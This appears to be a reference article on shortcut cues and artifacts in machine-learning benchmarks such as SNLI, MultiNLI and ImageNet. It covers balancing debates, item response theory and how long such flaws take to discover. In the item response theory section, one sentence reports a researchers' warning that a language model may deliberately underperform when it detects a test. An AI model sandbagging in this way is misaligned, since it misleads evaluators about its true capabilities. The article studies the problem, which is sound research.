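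For a single word, a z of 3.5 would be strong evidence of a real skew. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, and some would reach that level by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% threshold by 28,000, which raises the required z to about 5. The common word in the table would then fail. It would pass if its share were 35.7%, or if its share were still 35% over 40,000 occurrences, which would give a z of 7.1.

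So dataset size alone can make a tiny skew significant, and a large z shows that a skew is real but not that it is big enough to matter. Under Gardner and colleagues' own formula, the expected skew stays the same as a dataset grows and only becomes easier to detect, although they say that larger realistic datasets deviate more from a competency problem.

They did test whether models respond to the words with high z values, which in SNLI include "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment. They trained ALBERT, a variant of BERT, on SNLI and then gave it single words as input. On average, the 50 words with the highest z for a label raised the model's probability for that label more than the 50 with the lowest did. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural.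 The averages also mix strongly skewed words with slightly skewed ones, so they can't show that the slight skews have an effect.

The theory also implies that when test items are edited, as in contrast sets, half the edits should reverse the answer. Suppose a word appears with "yes" 60% of the time. If every edit reverses the answer and leaves the word in place, the word appears with "no" 60% of the time in the edited items. If half the edits reverse the answer, the skew disappears. In one set of yes-or-no questions, the median reversal rate across words was 43%, and almost all the skews vanished. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews were about as skewed as the originals.

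### What full balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is not enough and that balancing everything goes too far. They illustrate the first problem with four training phrases: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the single words are balanced. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

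Balancing pairs of words as well can remove what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with the logical function "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the result, but the pair determines it completely. Balancing the pairs would mean adding each one again with the wrong result, and then no model could learn the function. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether any level of balancing removes every spurious correlation and still leaves something to learn.

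They also argue that balancing removes knowledge people need. People usually assume that someone who gets a gift is happy and that an elephant is taller than a zebra, and they drop these assumptions when the context contradicts them. A model trained on data in which gifts please and displease people equally often could not learn the first assumption. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, which they do want models to unlearn. Instead of balancing data, they would rather give models more varied contexts and let them decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa model a sentence in which a film, to the writer's "great surprise", wasn't what the writer had expected. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model had to pick a label and chose positive with 99.99% confidence.

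Much of this criticism concerns training data. A balanced test set stops a model from scoring well on that assumption alone, but the model keeps whatever it learned about gifts elsewhere. Gardner and colleagues want balanced data mainly for evaluation and only "presumably" for training, and they never ask for balanced pairs. Their rule is therefore easier to defend for tests than for training sets. Even in a test, though, it would exclude the ordinary use of background knowledge, which many common-sense benchmarks are partly meant to measure.

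### Pizza and "amazing"

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that the rule also treats very different cues alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label in sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does. In Eisenstein's terms, both words are informative, but the label is invariant only to changes in "pizza". He regards "pizza" as an artifact worth removing because people elsewhere may dislike pizza, whereas "amazing" is unlikely to become negative.

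Eisenstein works this out with a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza and sushi. The probability that a pizza review is positive is (1 + α)/2, where α sets how strongly reviewers favour pizza, so α = 0.4 gives 70%. Setting α to zero removes the cue in "pizza". To remove every cue, the grammar must also use negation in exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones. Real speakers don't do that, so he expects almost no natural dataset to meet the rule. When negation is balanced this way, "not" no longer predicts the label, but adding it to a sentence still reverses the meaning.

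Neither test distinguishes negation, the best-known artifact in natural language inference, from legitimate cues. The word "not" helps predict the label, but so do many legitimate words, and changing "not" often changes the right answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that cues like this, which affect the label and also mislead models, are more common in language tasks than cues like "pizza". Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious cue requires knowledge of the task. For SNLI, we know that the task is to compare two sentences, and that negation in one sentence predicts the label by itself mainly because of how workers wrote contradictions.

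### What a flawed benchmark is still good for

In his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all the usual criticisms of benchmarks, including that models exploit artifacts. But he argues that benchmarks have driven the field's progress, and that a theory of benchmarks has to explain why. In his view, benchmarks are scientifically useful mainly for ranking models, and the rankings carry over to new data better than the scores do. Although more than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, a small set of tiny images, its ranking of popular models largely agrees with ImageNet's.

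The new test sets of Recht and colleagues support his view. So does a study that Schwartz and Stanovsky cite, in which small, artificial reading tests ranked models much as SQuAD did. But if an artificial test gives the same ranking, the ranking reveals little about reading in particular. Rankings also don't always hold across test sets. In Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa's lead over BERT almost disappeared in the rounds that workers wrote to fool RoBERTa.

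Hardt limits the claim to the ImageNet years. Outsiders don't know how much a company has trained its language model for a test, so he recommends training every model on the same task data before comparing them. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones, a problem familiar from voting systems. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

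Raji and colleagues focus less on which model ranks first than on what people conclude from the ranking. They argue that no finite dataset can represent a general ability such as understanding language, and that adding more tasks would not help. They would keep benchmarks for specific, well-described jobs and study broader abilities with other methods, such as audits, error analysis and tests that remove one part of a system at a time. This is compatible with most of what Hardt says, because a ranking can guide engineers well even if the benchmark's name misleads everyone else.

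Bean and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence on this. They started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model's screening left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

| Finding | Share of the 445 articles (%) |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Treat it as made up of several abilities | 61.2 |
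| Score answers at least partly by exact match | 81.3 |
| Use only artificial tasks | 28.5 |
| Offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Compare the results with a similar benchmark | 35.2 |
| Compare the results with human performance | 32.4 |
| Report uncertainty or use statistical tests | 16.0 |

Since nearly half of the definitions were contested, only about 41% of the articles had one that most researchers would accept. The standard for evidence of validity was lenient, because it included authors' own suggestions that their design captured what users want. The last row is a problem for Hardt's position too, because without an estimate of uncertainty, readers can't tell whether the first-ranked model is better than the second.

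The review's main limit is that it counts what authors wrote. A benchmark can measure its capability well even if its authors never argued that it does, although readers then have no reason to assume so. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on the 46 articles they double-checked, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The keywords excluded older image and inference benchmarks, and the review covers few benchmarks that companies published themselves.

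### Measuring what the questions test

Researchers can also use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together from the answers. Recht and colleagues used a simple version to explain their results. In their version, a model with skill s has probability Φ(s − τ) of correctly classifying a picture of difficulty τ, where Φ is the bell curve's cumulative probability. This probability is 50% when skill equals difficulty and rises with skill.

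*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, accounts for several skills at once and estimates how sharply each question separates models that are strong in a skill from weak ones. The researchers applied it to the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. The method used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, and it found two main dimensions, which the researchers identified as safety and general reasoning.

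Most benchmarks correlated with the trait they were meant to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, instead correlated mainly with reasoning, as Desai and colleagues had also found by comparing rankings. WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, also correlated mainly with reasoning, but negatively, because it counts failing to supply the knowledge as the right outcome. Some benchmarks combine different things in one score. In HarmBench, results on requests for phishing emails correlated with safety much more strongly than results on requests for copyrighted song lyrics did.

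Ai2 says that such findings don't necessarily make a benchmark flawed. The findings also depend on which benchmarks were analyzed. Finding two dimensions is unsurprising with six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, and a different collection might split reasoning into several. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues fitted similar item response models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, and they warn that a language model may deliberately underperform when it detects a test. Item response theory can show that BBQ's questions behave like reasoning questions for these 100 models, but researchers still have to change the questions to find out which cue or skill the models use.

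## How long it takes to discover the gap

How much a gap between score and capability misleads researchers depends partly on how long it goes unnoticed. Three dates matter. The first warning is a result or remark that could have raised suspicion. The first demonstration is an experiment in which a model gets much of its score through a shortcut. The discovery lag is the time from the benchmark's release to that demonstration. The publication that changed practice is the one after which other researchers adopted a new check or a rebuilt test. For SNLI, that publication came two and a half years after the first warning.

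### SNLI from 2015 to 2018

In 2014, Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier showed that features such as negation and word overlap strongly predicted the labels in SICK, as Gururangan and colleagues recount. SNLI's makers knew that SICK had such patterns. They blamed them on SICK's partly automatic construction, unlike that of SNLI, whose hypotheses were all written by people.

The first warning about SNLI itself appeared in the paper that introduced it. Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier with three sets of features. The smallest set ignored which words the sentences contained and used only measures such as their overlap and difference in length. The next set added the hypothesis's words and two-word phrases, and pairs of words with one from each sentence. The full set also paired two-word phrases across the sentences.

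| Features | SNLI test (%) | SICK test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap and length only | 50.4 | 69.6 |
| Plus hypothesis words and word pairs | 71.6 | 77.0 |
| Plus pairs of two-word phrases | 78.2 | 77.8 |

Specific words added 21 points on SNLI and 7 on SICK. In hindsight the larger gain on SNLI looks suspicious, but it is only a hint, because SICK has far fewer training examples from which a classifier can learn about individual words. The second step also added two kinds of feature at once, words from the hypothesis and word pairs that use the premise too. Keeping only the hypothesis's words would have given a hypothesis-only baseline, but the paper does not report one.

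Bowman and colleagues noticed that their models tried to "shortcut this kind of inference through lexical cues". All the models wrongly classified "A young girl throws sand toward the ocean" as entailing "A girl can't stand the ocean", presumably because "throws" and "can't stand" tend to occur in similar contexts. That cue involves both sentences, whereas the artifacts that later became famous are in the hypothesis alone.

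In January 2016, Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, described what he and his colleagues had found by tagging 100 random test pairs by hand. He listed several strategies that annotators had used:

| How the annotator wrote the hypothesis | Pairs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Added a prepositional phrase | 4 | 4 neutral |
| Added an adjective or adverb | 5 | 4 neutral, 1 entailment |
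| Wrote "There is" or "There are" and one thing from the premise | 3 | 3 entailment |
| Wrote something unrelated | 2 | 2 contradiction |
| Inserted a negation | 1 | 1 contradiction |

In 14 of these 15 cases, the label was the most common one for that strategy. The sample is tiny, and choosing the most common label after seeing the data inflates the result, but the breakdown already suggested a link between how people wrote a hypothesis and its label.

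Bowman was checking for negation, which he called "extremely easy to detect" and somewhat common in SICK. He found it in one pair out of 100, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. He also counted a negation only if the rest of the hypothesis roughly matched the premise, which could exclude a sentence such as "Nobody is outside". More importantly, negation was only one of many cues. A person who reads 100 pairs is unlikely to notice that "tall" is associated with the neutral label, because the word is too rare.

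The first demonstration came incidentally from a Stanford course project that tested whether adding the original photographs would help a model with SNLI. In *Multimodal Natural Language Inference*, Sitzmann, Marek and Keselman trained classifiers on different combinations of photograph, premise and hypothesis. They expected a score of about 33% from the hypothesis alone, but a neural network scored 64.6%, compared with 73.3% when it also had the premise.

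The students also tested a linear classifier that used only the hypothesis's words and two-word phrases, one of the feature types in the SNLI paper. It scored 62.1%, which suggests that those features could have accounted for much of the rise from 50.4% to 71.6% in 2015, although the classifier used a reduced set of 10,000.

Sitzmann and colleagues recognised that they had found a weakness in the dataset but did not identify its cause. They suggested that annotators might lack variety in tone. They also misreported Bowman's post, citing it as evidence that many contradictions simply negate the premise.

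The project report is undated, but it cites a paper from May 2016, and Christopher Potts, one of SNLI's makers, dates the project to 2016 in the lecture slides *Natural Language Inference*. The students had consulted SNLI's makers about a technical detail of their word representations, but it is unclear whether the makers knew of the hypothesis-only result at the time.

Bowman's post had hinted at a second dataset, which became MultiNLI. Williams and colleagues downloaded most of its source texts in December 2016, probably months after the student project, and collected hypotheses in largely the same way as for SNLI. They wanted to replace SNLI because it covered only one genre and models scored highly on it, not because of how annotators had worded the hypotheses.

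They did look for trivial examples and found, for instance, that only 0.9% of MultiNLI's hypotheses were just the premise with words deleted, compared with 2.5% in SNLI. Like most of Bowman's tags, this check compared the two sentences. That was a natural choice for a task about how two sentences relate, but it could not reveal a shortcut that needed only one of them.

In the final version of the MultiNLI paper, Williams and colleagues also warned that their models might be using negation to predict contradiction. Contradictions made up 48% of the development pairs with a negation, whereas no label accounted for much more than a third of all pairs. The models did slightly better on the pairs with a negation.

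Other researchers had published concerns in 2017. Poliak and colleagues cite one study that found gender, racial and other stereotypes in SNLI's hypotheses, and another warning that asking people to write hypotheses could lead to biased responses. Gururangan and colleagues, Poliak and colleagues, and Tsuchiya first published the hypothesis-only result in 2018, in separate papers. Bowman co-authored the first of these, which came out in March, when the student project was 15 to 22 months old.

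Poliak and colleagues credited the course project as an independent discovery and recommended that future dataset papers include a hypothesis-only baseline. Makers of later inference datasets, including Adversarial NLI and SEA-NLI, have reported one.

### Dates for thirteen benchmarks

No published study appears to have measured discovery lag across benchmarks, so the table below was compiled for this reference. The first four rows use months, or a range where the exact month is uncertain. The other nine use only years, so their lags are rough and provisional. Deciding which publication changed practice also takes some judgement.

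| Benchmark | Release | First warning | First demonstration | Publication that changed practice | Discovery lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Sept 2015 | 2015, release paper | May–Dec 2016 | Mar 2018 | 8–15 months |
| MultiNLI | Jan–June 2017 | 2016, student project on SNLI | Mar 2018 | Mar 2018 | 9–14 months |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Mar–Dec 2015 | 2015, release paper | June 2016 | June 2016 | 6–15 months |
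| Story Cloze | Apr 2016 | – | Feb 2017 | Feb 2017 | 10 months |
| VQA | 2015 | 2015, release paper | 2015, release paper | 2017 | none |
| COVID-19 X-ray sets | 2020 | 2018, pneumonia study | 2020 | 2020 | under 1 year |
| SQuAD | 2016 | – | 2017 | 2017 | about 1 year |
| SWAG | 2018 | 2018, BERT's score | 2019 | 2019 | about 1 year |
| Argument Reasoning Comprehension | 2017 | 2017, release paper | 2019 | 2019 | about 2 years |
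| Video-MME | 2024 | – | by 2026 | – | at most about 2 years |
| MMMU | 2023 | – | by 2026 | – | at most about 3 years |
| ImageNet (texture) | 2009 | – | 2018 | 2018 | about 9 years |
| PASCAL VOC (horse tag) | 2007 | – | about 2016 | 2019 | almost 10 years |

For the four benchmarks with monthly dates, the median lag is between 8 and 15 months. For all thirteen, the median is about a year, and the lags range from zero to almost ten years. The figures for Video-MME and MMMU are upper limits, because someone may have demonstrated a shortcut earlier. Shorter lags for those two would hardly change the median, since six of the thirteen lags are already close to a year.

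The ImageNet row is the most debatable because later work weakened the original claim about texture. Leaving it out would not change the rough median.

VQA's makers reported a question-only score themselves, so there was no delay in discovering the gap. According to Gururangan and colleagues, two further teams showed in 2016 that leading models exploited the biases in VQA. Acting on the result took longer, and the paired version that weakened those biases did not appear until 2017.

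The paper that introduced the CNN/Daily Mail questions also contained an overlooked hint. A crude rule based on the distance between words scored 50.9% on CNN, while a system that tried to analyse the roles in each sentence scored 40.2%. Chen and colleagues suspected that the second system had been a weak choice, since its parser had poor coverage. But they took the success of an earlier network by Felix Hill and colleagues, which considered only five words around each candidate name, as a further reason to question how much reading the task required.

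### Why some gaps took longer to find

Researchers can easily withhold part of the input when a benchmark has separable parts, such as a premise and a hypothesis or a story and its endings. A photograph has no such obvious division. Researchers needed style transfer, which was developed only in the mid-2010s, to expose the texture cue, and they used heatmaps of a classifier's calculations to find the horse tag. Jia and Liang exposed SQuAD's weakness within about a year by adding text instead of removing it, so a shortcut need not be separable to be discovered quickly.

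A hypothesis-only classifier was already easy to train in 2015, and three students could do it as a side experiment, so the effort required probably explains little of the delay. Most researchers seem to have lacked a reason to try it.

Competition gave researchers a reason to look for shortcuts in Story Cloze, since anyone who found one could use it to climb the rankings. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (2017) reports that 17 teams registered for a contest on the test and 10 submitted results. The paper by Schwartz and colleagues grew out of their entry. They set a new record of 75.2% by combining their style classifier with a language model. At about the same time, another team found that a model could reach 72.5% from the endings alone.

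A hypothesis-only model offered no such advantage on SNLI. It would have scored in the 60s when the best full model, according to Bowman's post, already scored 86.1%, so teams trying to win had little reason to train one. A team that had just set a record also had some reason not to look for an embarrassing explanation. The students ran the test to compare inputs, not to compete for the top score.

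Surprisingly high scores can also prompt researchers to look for flaws in a benchmark. Niven and Kao investigated the argument test because BERT's result seemed too good, and BERT's rapid success on SWAG led the dataset's makers to re-examine it. Low scores can discourage such checks. For about a year, no published model passed 60% on Story Cloze. Schwartz and colleagues note that this suggested the task was hard, but the endings contained telltale cues.

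People can miss a visible cue. Anyone browsing the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC could have seen the copyright tag, but those pictures were correctly labelled, so someone checking labels would have had no reason to flag them.

A discovery on one benchmark can speed up the next. Poliak and colleagues say that studies such as the one on Story Cloze inspired their hypothesis-only test. Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, who worked on the Story Cloze study, also worked on the paper by Gururangan and colleagues. The quick discovery of shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray collections fits this pattern, because the pneumonia study had shown two years earlier how a network could use the hospital as a cue. But the student project on SNLI did not prevent the same fault in MultiNLI, perhaps because it remained unpublished.

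These explanations overlap too much to separate with only thirteen cases. Both very long lags belong to image benchmarks, but both benchmarks also came out before 2010, when researchers had fewer tools for examining trained networks. The X-ray collections suggest that researchers can find shortcuts in images quickly when they already know what to look for.

### Why the true lag is probably longer

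A table of discovered shortcuts leaves out the undiscovered ones, so it can understate how long discovery takes. Suppose researchers find the flaws in half of a group of benchmarks one year after release and in the other half after six years. Three years after release, the table would include only the first half and show an average lag of one year, although the true average is 3.5 years. Similarly, a benchmark released in 2024 cannot have a recorded lag of nine years until 2033.

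Fame probably also shortens the recorded lags. Researchers have more reason to examine SNLI or ImageNet than a dataset that hardly anyone uses, and findings about famous benchmarks are easier to publish. The thirteen benchmarks here are all either well known or became examples because someone found a shortcut in them, so their median lag is a poor estimate for benchmarks in general.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a systematic study of benchmark lifetimes. The researchers examined 60 text benchmarks for language models and found documented quality problems in 40 of them. Those 40 were 51.5 months old on average, compared with 30.9 months for the other 20. Among other possible reasons, the researchers suggest that newer benchmarks may be better built and older ones may have received more scrutiny, but they say their data cannot distinguish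 between the explanations.

The benchmarks' ages also set a loose upper limit on the lag. Every documented problem came to light before the study, so in the 40 affected benchmarks the average time to the first documented problem was at most 51.5 months. This limit doesn't estimate how long shortcuts go unnoticed, because the documented problems include wrong answers, contamination and ambiguous questions.

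The main subject of the study is saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer distinguishes the best models. Akhtar and colleagues measure it by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the expected noise in their scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, SE is the standard error of their difference, and S approaches 1 as the models become indistinguishable. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an S of at least 0.7. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were already highly saturated.

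The exact shares depend on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculated the noise as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of items, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the first and fifth models score 90% and 88% on 10,000 questions. Treating the test as 100 questions gives an S of about 0.82, or high saturation, while using all 10,000 gives an S of practically zero. When the researchers switched to the actual number of items, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

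Saturation may mean that models have mastered the task rather than found a shortcut. But when a benchmark saturates quickly, a delay in discovering a shortcut is more harmful. If many benchmarks stop separating the best models within two years, a one-year delay can cover a large part of the time in which researchers use the score to compare leading models.

Researchers can find one shortcut and still miss others. The hypothesis-only papers appeared in 2018. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues published HANS, which exposed word-matching rules in models trained on MultiNLI. The lag for MultiNLI was therefore about one year for the first shortcut and about two for the second. Gururangan and colleagues mention another 2018 study, which found that a model used word-level rules to do well on SNLI.

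A dataset can also pass one check and still contain shortcuts. Lai and Hockenmaier identified strong cues in SICK in 2014, but in 2018 the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues did no better on SICK than the majority-class baseline. Some of the cues, such as word overlap, require both sentences, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can't use them.

### Whether researchers now find shortcuts sooner

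Researchers have begun to check more benchmarks at once. Song and colleagues audited video benchmarks and found that about a third of those released in 2025 and 2026 failed a check in which the model received no frames. The flaws in these benchmarks were therefore discovered at most two years after release.

That does not establish that lags have become shorter, because any flaw found by 2026 in a benchmark released in 2025 was necessarily found quickly. Researchers also demonstrated shortcuts within about two years in eight of the table's ten benchmarks released by 2018, although the table includes only benchmarks with known shortcuts. A fair comparison would take all the benchmarks released in a given year, whether or not they were known to be flawed, and count those in which researchers found flaws within, say, 24 months. Nobody appears to have done this for both older and newer benchmarks.

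Video-MME is a reason for doubt, because its makers checked for this shortcut before release. Zhang and colleagues later found that GPT-4o, released the same year as the benchmark, scored 47.0% from text alone. The gap was therefore probably large from the start, and the makers' check may have delayed its discovery by seeming to rule it out.

Language models have made some audits very cheap. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used them to compare the instructions, model solution, scoring program and software set-up of each task in benchmarks for AI agents. In ScienceAgentBench, a collection of 102 data-analysis tasks, they found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Nine subject experts and several rounds of review had missed them. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the model solution used another. In another task, the instructions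 asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring program checked for drug names.

Five language models together found 20 of the 24 faults that experts had identified when they re-examined 50 bioinformatics tasks. The models' audit cost less than $15. The detection rate does not show how many false alarms the models raised, and Tu and colleagues still want experts to review each finding.

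These are faults in individual tasks, and an auditor can find them by reading one task at a time. Reading SNLI pair by pair would not reveal its artifacts, so the auditor would still have to train a classifier on part of the input or count words across the dataset. Neither takes much time or computing power, so a lack of resources is no longer much of an excuse for omitting them.

Automated audits can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an attempt to check five safety benchmarks, including BBQ, by altering their items. It records five kinds of failure in the audit itself, including errors introduced while repairing earlier ones. None of these failures were visible in the numbers the audit would have reported. The study covered only two models and 200 items, so it cannot show how common such failures are. But an audit that wrongly clears a benchmark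 could delay the discovery of a gap by giving other researchers a reason to stop looking.
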